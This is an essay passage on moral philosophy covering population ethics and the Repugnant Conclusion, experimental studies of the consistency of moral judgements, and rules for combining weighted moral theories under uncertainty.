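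Parfit (2016) considered a further proposal, that enough lives of high quality would be better than any number of much less good lives, even though each of the less good lives adds as much value as the one before. This view can satisfy the conditions of Arrhenius's later theorems if it denies that one can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps. It then has to say that somewhere between an excellent life and a poor one, there is a loss that no increase in numbers can make up for. This way of avoiding the theorems may also fail under uncertainty. Any real act could lead to several different populations, and one can restate the theorems for gambles between populations without assuming that welfare changes in slight steps.

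### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarians keep transitivity and completeness and accept the conclusion that others find repugnant. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement with 29 signatories, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that its other properties may matter more. They also saw no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles imply this conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion itself or total utilitarianism.

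The signatories disagreed about the reasons. Some thought the intuition against the conclusion was unreliable, because people cannot grasp very large numbers, tend to imagine themselves as members of the populations, and may picture a life "barely worth living" as one that is actually bad. Some thought the impossibility theorems are good evidence for the conclusion. Others pointed out that the enormous population could probably never exist, so theories that differ about it may have the same implications for every choice people really face.

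They also argue that even theories famous for avoiding the conclusion imply something very like it. Suppose a million people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. According to average utilitarianism, it is then better to add 10,000 people with welfare 1 than ten people with welfare 100, because the first raises the average to about 0.01 and the second to about 0.001. If every plausible theory has some consequence of this kind, having one cannot be a reason to prefer one theory to another.

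Parfit came to a similar view about method late in his life. Zuber and colleagues quote his remark that "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". This is sound advice when we are much more certain that the premises are true than that the conclusion is false. But the premises here are also judgements that people find plausible, so someone can reasonably trust her reaction to the enormous population more than her view of mere addition. Critics have also complained that the statement contains little new argument and uses its many signatories to lend authority to an opinion. It does show, though, that many experts who disagree about much else regard the intuition as negotiable, which is some evidence against the claim in premise 5 that people would keep it on reflection.

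However, accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not avoid every impossibility result. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces the ban on it with a weaker condition that Arrhenius considered more convincing. Roughly, adding enough excellent lives to a population should sometimes be at least as good as adding a number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism violates this condition too. Ten lives at 100 add 1,000 units of welfare, but a hundred lives at −100 and 12,000 lives at 1 add 2,000. Someone who accepts the original conclusion may find it much harder to accept that adding the second group is better, despite its hundred terrible lives.

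The search for a theory that avoids these results has continued since the joint statement. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (January 2025) aims to do so without dropping the standard axioms of population economics. If a ranking of this kind is complete and transitive, Arrhenius's 2000 proof still applies, and the ranking must violate at least one of his other four conditions.

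## How consistent people's moral judgements are in experiments

Philosophers picked the judgements behind the paradoxes of population ethics because those judgements conflict with each other. Premise 3 is about the moral dispositions people use every day, so assessing it requires evidence about how people judge when two considerations favour different acts. Psychologists have a good deal of this evidence, and it is mixed.

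### Trolley cases and Greene's two processes

Much of the research uses the trolley cases, in which most people approve of throwing the switch but disapprove of pushing the man off the footbridge. These judgements don't contradict each other, since the principle of double effect allows both, but anyone whose only principle was to save the most lives would have to judge the two acts alike.

The American psychologist Joshua Greene explains the two judgements with a dual-process model, in which the thought of pushing the man provokes an emotional response against it, while a separate process of reasoning compares one death with five and favours pushing. In the switch case the emotional response is weak, so the comparison usually prevails. Psychologists call the judgement in favour of pushing utilitarian and the judgement against it deontological, meaning that it forbids a kind of act whatever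 the results.

In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. According to Quinlan and Cohen's *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in regions that researchers then associated with emotion, while dilemmas like the switch produced more in regions associated with working memory. People were also slow to approve of acts like pushing the man, which Greene's team took as a sign that people had to overcome an emotional response first.

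Quinlan and Cohen object that the scans showed differences between dilemmas, but did not show that people who approved of an act used different brain regions from people who condemned it. Researchers who label an answer "utilitarian" also assume that only utilitarian reasoning could have produced it. If half of the participants pull the lever, researchers usually infer that half reasoned as utilitarians, but the participants might have been guessing, asking what a decent person would do, or all reasoning in the same way and often making mistakes.

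Kahane (2012) points out in *On the Wrong Track* that the model makes two separate claims, that automatic processes produce deontological judgements and that controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. Some of the better evidence for the role of emotion comes from patients with brain damage. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weakened emotional responses, were much more willing than others to approve of acts like pushing the man. Greene has since accepted that neither kind of judgement is reliably faster, but he still thinks that different processes produce them. Dale and Gawronski, who examine Greene's use of the model to defend utilitarianism in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, write that many cognitive scientists reject it on empirical grounds.

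In 2012, Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that some moral dilemmas feel intractable because the mind treats the competing responses as "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences". This is the most important part of the theory for the question of axioms. People can weigh a desire for food against a desire for rest, but if the suggestion is right, they could not weigh a prohibition on killing against the number of lives saved. If many moral demands are like this, people's dispositions clash in a way that no set of weights could describe, which would count against the fallback proposal as well as against axioms. Cushman and Greene called the idea speculative and asked for someone to test it.

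### Changing the words

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that they could get contradictory answers about the same choice by describing it differently. In one version of their problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Another description of the same programs gives the deaths instead. Under program A, 600 people will die. Under program B, there is a one in four chance that nobody will die and a three in four chance that 800 will. People tend to choose A when they read about lives saved and B when they read about deaths.

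Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, put this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%. The wording affected the philosophers' choices at least as much as the others'.

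Different people saw the two wordings, but if the groups were alike, at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently had they seen the other wording. The judgements "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true of the same two programs. This inconsistency is much more serious than the woman's conflict at the neighbour's store, because both of her obligations could be genuine.

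One defence of the participants is that they did not take the numbers as exact. They could have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600 will die". It would then make sense to prefer program A in one wording and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who already knew the problem should then have been less affected, since they presumably knew that the numbers were exact, and that the pattern should have been equally strong in the second problem each person saw. But people who knew the problem were not less affected, and the pattern was weaker in the second problem, where choices moved towards the ones people would have made under the first problem's wording.

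The framing effect is strong evidence that people's judgements are inconsistent, but weak evidence for premise 3, which is about clashes between different moral dispositions. The two descriptions of the disease appeal to the same moral values. People contradict themselves because they treat losses and gains differently, as they also do with money.

### Changing the order

People's verdicts on trolley cases also depend on which case they see first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes such effects as widespread in research on moral decisions. Some philosophers have answered with what Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence: almost all the early studies tested people without philosophical training, so they don't show that trained philosophers make the same mistakes.

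In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The order in which cases were presented affected all three groups' judgements by a similar amount. According to an early report of the data, *instability of philosophers judgments* (2011), 54% of the philosophers judged a pair of cases morally equivalent when the cases were presented in one order, and 73% did when the order was reversed.

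In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect. Each participant rated the switch case and either the usual footbridge case or a version in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The two cases appeared in random order, and the scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The last column of the table gives the size of the order effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied.

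| Act | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Size of effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pushing a man off the footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Dropping a man through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

On average, people who saw the switch first thought that throwing it was slightly good, and people who had just considered pushing the man thought it was slightly bad. Participants gave the two actions the same rating 24% of the time when the switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second.

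Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on each case as the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller for participants who were familiar with trolley problems, claimed expertise on them, or had a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. There were only 99 specialists, so the apparent difference between the groups may be due to chance. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested five kinds of bias and found that some affected ethicists too, although ethicists did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

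People's opinions about general principles may be steadier. In the first study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the principle of double effect after one order of cases and 46% after the other. The second study did not replicate this result, as 59% endorsed the principle when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. But the choice of cases affected their opinion of another principle. After the trapdoor case, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming him less personally, compared with 22% after the footbridge case.

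These results matter for the descriptive project, which treats people's judgements as data. If a philosopher's verdict on the switch depends on what she read a minute earlier, there may be no single verdict for an axiom to reproduce. The project must then either fit the average answer or treat part of the variation as error. Measured by description length, a short principle that gets the firm judgements right and the unstable ones wrong loses little, because no principle could have predicted the unstable ones without also including the order of the questions.

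### Adjusting judgements until they fit

Order effects may result from people trying to be consistent, even though they look irrational. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people notices that diverting the trolley with a switch also kills one to save five, so she judges that more harshly too. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell developed a general theory of this kind in *Deontological Coherence* (2016). They think that people reason about rights and duties by adjusting all their relevant beliefs until they fit together, with no belief serving as a fixed axiom from which the rest follow.

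Their proposed mechanism is constraint satisfaction. Each belief has a degree of acceptance, and any two related beliefs either support or oppose each other. Accepting one belief raises the acceptance of those it supports and lowers the acceptance of those it opposes. These changes affect other beliefs until the degrees of acceptance stop changing. Suppose the woman is inclined to think both that she may take the food and that the neighbour would mind very much, and these two beliefs oppose each other. If her brother's need pushes her towards taking the food, she may come to believe that the neighbour would not mind, though she has learned nothing new about him.

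Holyoak and Dan Simon had already found shifts like this in a 1999 study that used a legal case. A company was suing an investor who had posted a damaging message about it on an online bulletin board. Before reading the case, participants gave their opinions on several points that would matter in it, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Their answers to the different points were largely unrelated. After deciding the case, they accepted most of the points that favoured the side they had chosen.

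This theory explains why the order of the trolley cases affects people's judgements of the switch case more than the footbridge case. If people are more confident that pushing the man is wrong, that judgement should move less when they try to make their two judgements agree. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell go further and say there is plenty of evidence that people change their moral opinions by reasoning about consistency. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that they cite only three papers for this claim, all on order effects. An order effect is indirect evidence, since a participant might give the second case a similar rating because the first number is still in her mind.

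If Holyoak and Powell are right, people want their moral judgements to cohere and partly succeed in making them do so, but the judgements they end up with depend on where they start. A philosopher who considers the footbridge case first and one who considers the switch case first may each reach consistent judgements about the two cases, yet disagree about the switch. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will lead people from their present judgements to a single set of principles.

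### A dilemma that allows compromise

Trolley cases force people to satisfy one consideration fully and neglect the other, whereas real dilemmas usually allow something in between. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) gives an example close to the woman's. A forager has caught too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother. His neighbour, who is smoking fish for her grandchildren's visit, gives him less than he asks for. He can steal all of her fish or none, but if she has ten left, he may feel that taking three would be right.

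Guzmán and colleagues accept that natural selection produced separate dispositions for dealing with relatives, exchange partners and allies. They add that it also produced a system for resolving conflicts between these dispositions, because compromise would often have served ancestral people better than neglecting an obligation completely. This fills a gap in the argument from evolution. Selection need not have made the dispositions consistent, but an animal still has to choose an action, and a mechanism that combines conflicting dispositions well could increase its fitness.

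The proposed system first gives each value a weight and constructs a rightness function, which gives every option a person can conceive of a number for how right it seems. It also represents which options are available, then selects the available option with the highest number. People are not aware of these steps, only of a feeling that one option is the most right.

To test this idea, Guzmán and colleagues devised a dilemma about a war between two countries, A and B. Country A is certain to win. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers from the two sides will die but almost no civilians. If it bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Country A can also bomb less and kill fewer civilians, sparing about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants had to choose the combination of deaths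 they felt was morally right.

The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each participant judged 21 scenarios in random order. The number of soldiers at risk varied from 2 to 7 million, and the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed varied from 1.17 to 7. Fifteen scenarios offered a compromise and six offered only the two extremes. Everyone judged the 21 scenarios twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, 845 participants read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

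Most people (71%) chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians but fewer than it took to save all the soldiers. If the prohibition on killing civilians were absolute, they should have killed either none or, when reasoning prevailed, as many as it took. Accidental choices can't explain the compromises, because in each version of the dilemma, 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times, and on average they compromised in almost nine of the fifteen scenarios that allowed it.

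These results count heavily against the claim that people cannot trade the lives of innocents against other lives. Some people may still treat the prohibition as absolute, since 367 participants gave the same extreme answer every time. It is also doubtful whether choosing a number of deaths for a distant country provokes the same response as imagining pushing a man with one's own hands. Guzmán and colleagues expected it to, because the bombing uses the civilians as a means and attacks of this kind have caused moral outrage. But someone who could never bring herself to push the man might still treat the war as a policy problem. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* adds that real situations seldom have such a clear exchange rate, and that people who see a decision as a moral one often avoid trade-offs altogether.

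### A test of consistency from economics

A person might compromise often but without any pattern, so Guzmán and colleagues tested whether participants' choices fitted together using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Economists use GARP to check whether someone's purchases at different prices could all serve the same preferences. If a person chooses one option when she could have had another, she reveals that she considers it at least as good. GARP requires that her later choices never reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she considers the rejected option better.

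A participant can break it with just two choices. Suppose they answer two of the scenarios as follows, where the numbers are millions of survivors.

| | At risk | She chooses | She could have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 4 civilians, 6 soldiers | 0 civilians, 6 soldiers | 1 civilian, 4 soldiers |
| Scenario 2 | 2 civilians, 7 soldiers | 1 civilian, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 7 soldiers |

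In scenario 1, she prefers saving 6 million soldiers to saving 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. Her choice implies that saving 6 million soldiers is also better than saving 1 million civilians and only 3 million soldiers, since that is worse than the option she rejected. In scenario 2, she saves 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers when she could have saved 7 million soldiers. Since saving 7 million soldiers is better than saving 6 million, this choice implies that saving 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers is better than saving 6 million soldiers, which contradicts her first choice. She kills civilians when each death saves one and a half soldiers, but spares half of them when each death would save three and a half. No rightness function on which saving more lives is always better could produce both choices.

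With 21 scenarios, participants have many more ways to be inconsistent, because each choice has implications for the others. They can violate GARP up to 152 times, and simulated participants who answered at random did so a median of 61 times. Yet 71% of the real participants never violated it when neither the civilians nor the soldiers were willing, 77% when the civilians supported the war, and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered.

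People who always give the same extreme answer pass this test automatically. Someone who never kills a civilian is perfectly consistent however simple her reasoning is. The critical evidence therefore comes from people who compromised. These are the results for the version in which nobody was willing:

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
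| Those who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Those who switched between the extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random answer | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from those that participants gave to the scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

In the other two versions, 64% and 58% of those who compromised had no violations. They did better than simulated participants who were perfectly consistent except for a single slip. Simulated participants whose answers were drawn from those of real participants save more soldiers when each civilian death saves more of them, as people do on average, but they still violate GARP dozens of times. So the consistency comes from how each person's own answers fit together.

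Guzmán and colleagues argue that deliberate reasoning could not achieve this, because a participant who tried to avoid violations by checking each new answer against the earlier ones would have to keep up to 435 comparisons in mind. But she could also avoid violations without checking anything. If she always spares half of the civilians and saves half of the soldiers, her choices satisfy GARP perfectly, apart from rounding, because they maximise the product of surviving civilians and surviving soldiers in every scenario. Some participants may have followed a rule of thumb like this one. They cannot all have done so, because the average share of soldiers saved rose with the number of soldiers that each civilian death would save. Under the halfway rule, it would have stayed at 50%.

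This kind of consistency is also not special to morality. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller reported that most people who divide money between themselves and a stranger at different exchange rates also satisfy GARP, or come very close. The war study may therefore have measured a general ability to make trade-offs, which people also use for moral questions. If so, its results would still count against the idea that moral demands are non-negotiable, but they would give less support to the claim that natural selection built a system specifically for moral trade-offs.

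### The weights people used

Guzmán and colleagues also estimated the rightness function of an imaginary participant who gives the average answer to every scenario. If c civilians and s soldiers survive, the function is

v = α<sup>1/σ</sup> c<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−α)<sup>1/σ</sup> s<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>

The number α is the weight on civilians and lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, civilians and soldiers matter equally. The number σ measures how strongly choices respond to the rate at which civilian deaths save soldiers. It came out close to 2 in every version, and if we round it to 2 the function becomes much simpler:

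v = √(αc) + √((1−α)s)

Square roots grow more and more slowly, so saving the first million civilians adds as much to v as saving the next three million. The function therefore favours compromises. A function that just added up weighted lives would always be highest at one extreme or the other, except in a tie. The table shows the estimated weights and, for the scenario with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the choice that maximises the simpler function.

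| Version | Weight on civilians (α) | Civilians spared, millions | Soldiers saved, millions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

When the weight on civilians is 0.80 and equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, saving one more civilian adds twice as much to v as saving one more soldier. It does not add four times as much, because the ratio of the weights also goes under a square root.

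Participants gave civilians less weight when the civilians had supported the war and more when the soldiers had volunteered. This makes moral sense, because people who choose to take part in a war seem to have less claim to protection from it. Most individuals were coherent in this respect too. Across their two rounds, 69% of participants never sacrificed more people from a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing, compared with fewer than 1% of simulated participants who responded only to the numbers.

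But an average can hide large differences between people. If half of people always spared the civilians and the other half always saved the soldiers, the average answer would look like a compromise that nobody had chosen. Most participants in this study did compromise, but each had their own pattern of answers, and the three estimated weights may not describe any one of them.

### Greene's reply

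Greene (2023) responded in a letter to the journal that published the study, arguing mainly that his theory leaves room for compromises. He also argued that his model allows judgements to respond to moral incentives, such as the number of lives an act would save, and cited a 2014 paper he wrote with Amitai Shenhav on how the brain integrates emotional responses with assessments of consequences.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) say that he misses the central finding that people's compromises are consistent with each other. The simulated participants who respond to incentives show that responsiveness alone does not lead to consistency. According to the reply, Greene had also distinguished emotions that act as an alarm from emotions that act as a currency, and had treated the response to killing innocents as an alarm, which rules out compromise. The 2014 paper measures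 only how acceptable people find the extreme options, and it doesn't specify how many civilians should die when the two processes disagree. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that no version of the dual-process model can explain the results.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose that one process favours killing no civilians, the other favours saving all the soldiers, and the mind goes halfway between them. The result is the halfway rule, which satisfies GARP, as would going a third of the way every time. A dual-process theorist would still need to explain why people moved further towards saving the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but she could suppose that the second process gains influence as the benefits grow. Cosmides and colleagues are right that Greene's model did not predict this pattern, whereas theirs did. Any version of the dual-process model that accounts for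 the data must also drop the claim that the two demands can't be traded off at any rate.

### A new function for each situation

The war study supports the view that a person's conflicting values have weights. It offers less support for axioms, because Guzmán and colleagues think that the mind constructs a rightness function for the situation at hand and discards it afterwards. They cite the 78% of participants who judged the two versions of the dilemma differently. Most of these people were consistent within each version, and 49% of them had no violations in either, so they seem to have used different weights for the two versions.

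A defender of axioms could fairly say that the participants in this experiment may have followed a single principle all along, that people who willingly take part in a war have a weaker claim to protection. One rightness function could then cover both versions, with willingness as an additional variable. But in the theory, many other things can change the weights. The forager may feel entitled to more fish if he helped his neighbour generously last week and she has been stingy in return. He may feel less entitled if he caught little because he was lazy. His duty to his brother does not depend on whether his brother ever returns a favour. A general principle would need a rule for setting the weights in every kind of situation, and the theory gives no reason to expect that rule to be short.

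It also gives no reason to expect the weights from different situations to agree. Each participant gave all her answers in a single session of about 15 minutes, so she may have settled on a weight early and kept to it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found something similar with prices in a 2003 study. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and then bid for various goods. Those with high numbers bid considerably more, but nearly everyone bid more for the better of two similar items. A person's moral judgements could likewise be consistent within a session even if the weight behind them depends on something irrelevant. This would explain how the same people can pass a strict test of consistency and still give different answers when the order of two trolley cases changes.

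Suppose that when the woman divides food between her brother and the neighbour, she treats a loaf for her brother as worth two for the neighbour. When she divides it between the neighbour and a cousin, she treats a loaf for the neighbour as worth two for the cousin. When she divides it between her brother and the cousin, she treats their loaves as equal. She could satisfy GARP perfectly in each situation, but the first two rates imply that a loaf for her brother is worth four for the cousin, so no single scale can reproduce all three. The war study could not have detected this kind of inconsistency, because every scenario traded the lives of the same two groups.

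## Modelling a person as a weighted set of rule systems

The fallback proposal describes the woman at the neighbour's store with several weighted rule systems instead of one short set of axioms. It has no single author, but philosophers and computer scientists developed most of its parts while studying moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act without knowing which moral theory is correct.

### The parts of the model

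Call the rule systems R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>n</sub>. Each is consistent on its own, and their weights are positive numbers that add up to one:

w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub> = 1

An aggregation rule then combines the weighted verdicts. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines almost the same structure, in which each moral theory assigns every available act a choiceworthiness, a number that is positive for good acts and negative for bad ones.

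Many rule systems supply less than that. A system might only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, or rank them from best to worst without showing how far apart they are. This limits the choice of aggregation rule. For example, nobody can add up scores from a list of commandments without first deciding how bad it is to break each one.

Suppose the woman has three rule systems. The first covers what relatives owe each other and has a weight of 0.40. The second covers relieving anyone's suffering and has a weight of 0.35. The third covers agreements and property and has a weight of 0.25.

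### What the weights measure

A weight can measure how strongly a person is attached to a rule system. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) describes moral views this way, as a network of ideas with positive or negative charges and stronger or weaker connections. In one of its examples, a woman opposes abortion because she connects it with murder. Murder has a charge of −10 and the connection has a strength of 2, so together they contribute −20 to her view of abortion, outweighing the value she places on bodily autonomy. A man with the same ideas, but no connection between abortion and murder, reaches the opposite view. Genes, culture and experience set these strengths, so either person would have had different ones after a different childhood.

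In the literature on moral uncertainty, a weight is usually a credence, a degree of belief that a theory is true. Someone with a credence of 0.35 in utilitarianism thinks it is probably false. Credences add up to one because the theories exclude each other and the person assumes that one of them is right, whereas the attachments in our model add up to one only because we divide each by the total. A person who cares strongly about family and fairness can therefore have the same weights as someone who cares only a little about both. Arguments also affect credences and attachments differently. Someone who finds a decisive objection to utilitarianism should reduce her credence in it to almost zero, but she might still care about suffering as much as before.

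In the fallback proposal, the weights are attachments. The proposal allows more than one of the systems to be correct, just as Ross thought that more than one of his prima facie duties was real. However, most of the aggregation rules that people have studied were designed for credences, and some objections to them are weaker when the weights are attachments.

### Voting on options

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted vote. Suppose the woman has a sack of grain to give away and cannot divide it. She could give it to her brother, to a cousin in the next village who is hungrier than anyone else, or to the neighbour, who lent her grain last year. Her brother is the least hungry of the three, but she once told him that he could have some if any was left over. Her three systems rank the options like this:

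| System | Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.40 | Brother | Cousin | Neighbour |
| Suffering | 0.35 | Cousin | Neighbour | Brother |
| Agreements | 0.25 | Neighbour | Brother | Cousin |

Giving the grain to her brother beats giving it to the cousin by 0.65 to 0.35, because both the kinship system and the agreements system favour it. The cousin beats the neighbour by 0.75 to 0.25, but the neighbour beats the brother by 0.60 to 0.40. The overall preferences are therefore circular, although none of the three rankings is. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows that they can arise in the same way between moral theories.

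A person who decided by such votes would show order effects even if each of her rule systems were perfectly stable, because whoever she considered last would win. If she compares her brother with the cousin first and then compares the winner with the neighbour, the neighbour gets the grain. If she starts with the cousin and the neighbour, her brother gets it, and if she starts with the neighbour and her brother, the cousin gets it.

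She could avoid the circle by using the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the cousin scores 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.10, the brother 1.05 and the neighbour 0.85. This ranking is consistent, but the cousin leads only because the neighbour is on the list. If the neighbour moved away, the brother would beat the cousin by 0.65 to 0.35. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, every rule that works from rankings alone has some such defect. No such rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how the systems rank those two, and avoid handing every decision to a single system.

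### Voting on principles

A weighted vote can also produce a contradiction. Let p be the principle that serious need can override ownership, and q the principle that a person should help her own family before equally needy strangers. The kinship system includes both. The suffering system includes p but rejects q, because it gives relatives no priority. The agreements system rejects p but includes q, because people in the village expect each family to look after its own members.

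| System | Weight | p | q | p and q |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suffering | 0.35 | Yes | No | No |
| Agreements | 0.25 | No | Yes | No |
| Total weight in favour | | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The woman accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". These three judgements cannot all be true, even though each rule system's own judgements are consistent. So a person built entirely from consistent rule systems may still contradict herself.

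The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. No procedure that treats all voters alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent judgements. Weights let some voters count for more than others, but this doesn't solve the problem, as the case of three systems shows. We assume that whether the woman accepts a proposition depends only on which systems accept it, and we call a group of systems decisive if she accepts whatever exactly that group accepts. She must accept either a proposition or its negation, but not both, so a group is decisive exactly when the remaining systems are not. If no system were decisive alone, every pair would be. She would then accept p if only the kinship and suffering systems accepted it, and q if only the kinship and agreements systems accepted it. To be consistent, she would also have to accept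 "p and q", which only the kinship system accepts. That system would then be decisive alone, which contradicts the assumption that none is. The only way to guarantee consistency under these assumptions is to let one system decide every proposition.

She can avoid the contradiction by treating some propositions as more basic than others. If she votes only on p and on q and deduces the rest, she accepts both and has a reason to take food for her brother. If she votes directly on whether to take the food, and the argument for taking it depends on both principles, only 0.40 of the weight supports taking it, so she leaves the food and has to give up one of the principles. The two procedures correspond to an old disagreement in ethics between those who trust general principles and those who trust judgements about particular cases, which consistent rule systems and exact weights do not settle.

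### Following the heaviest system

If one system has to settle everything, the heaviest is the obvious choice. Newberry and Ord discuss this rule under the name "My Favourite Theory". The result is consistent because the heaviest system is. But the weights of the other systems then make no difference, and the outcome depends on how we count systems. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with a credence of 90% in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If her 90% is spread equally over ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 9%, and egoism becomes her favourite theory. The woman's kinship system has the same problem. If we describe it as two systems, one about siblings and one about more distant relatives, each with a weight of 0.20, the suffering system becomes the heaviest although nothing about her has changed.

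The person could instead add up the weights of the views that permit each option and choose the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord illustrate the difference with Kira, who is choosing her dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the lentil curry least. Three of the four are welfare views, and each permits only the option that is best for the creatures it counts.

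| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
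| Total credence that permits it | | 40% | 50% | 30% |

Following her favourite theory leads her to the pork pie, while choosing the option most likely to be permissible leads her to the linguine. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. On the first view, she loses only a little pleasure by eating the curry, but on the others the wrong dinner involves killing a creature that matters or breaking an absolute rule. An aggregation rule that included the stakes would probably select the curry. The same four consistent views, with the same weights, can therefore lead to three different dinners, depending on how they are aggregated.

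### Adding up scores

To take account of the stakes, one can multiply each system's score for an act by the system's weight and add up the results:

V(a) = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>(a) + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>(a) + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>(a)

Here u<sub>i</sub>(a) is the score that system i gives to act a. When the weights are credences, philosophers call V the act's expected choiceworthiness, by analogy with expected utility. This rule avoids the circular rankings that voting can produce, because it gives every act a single number. If every system scores one act above another, that act also gets the higher total.

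The difficulty is that the scores have to be on the same scale. Suppose only two systems bear on whether to take the neighbour's food, kinship with a weight of 0.6 and property with 0.4. The kinship system gives taking the food 10 and leaving it 1, and the property system gives taking it 1 and leaving it 10. The totals are 6.4 for taking the food and 4.6 for leaving it. Now double both of the property system's scores. This changes only the unit, so the system's ranking and the proportions between its scores stay the same. But the totals become 6.8 for taking the food and 8.6 for leaving it, so the woman should now leave it.

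The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, found this problem even between two closely related theories. In a world with one person, whose happiness is 9, adding a second person whose happiness is 5 raises total happiness by 5 and lowers average happiness by 2. Someone with credence X in total utilitarianism and 1 − X in average utilitarianism might calculate 5X − 2(1 − X), which favours adding the person if X is above 29%. If she counts a unit of average happiness as worth two units of total happiness, X has to be above 44%. Neither theory specifies which conversion is correct.

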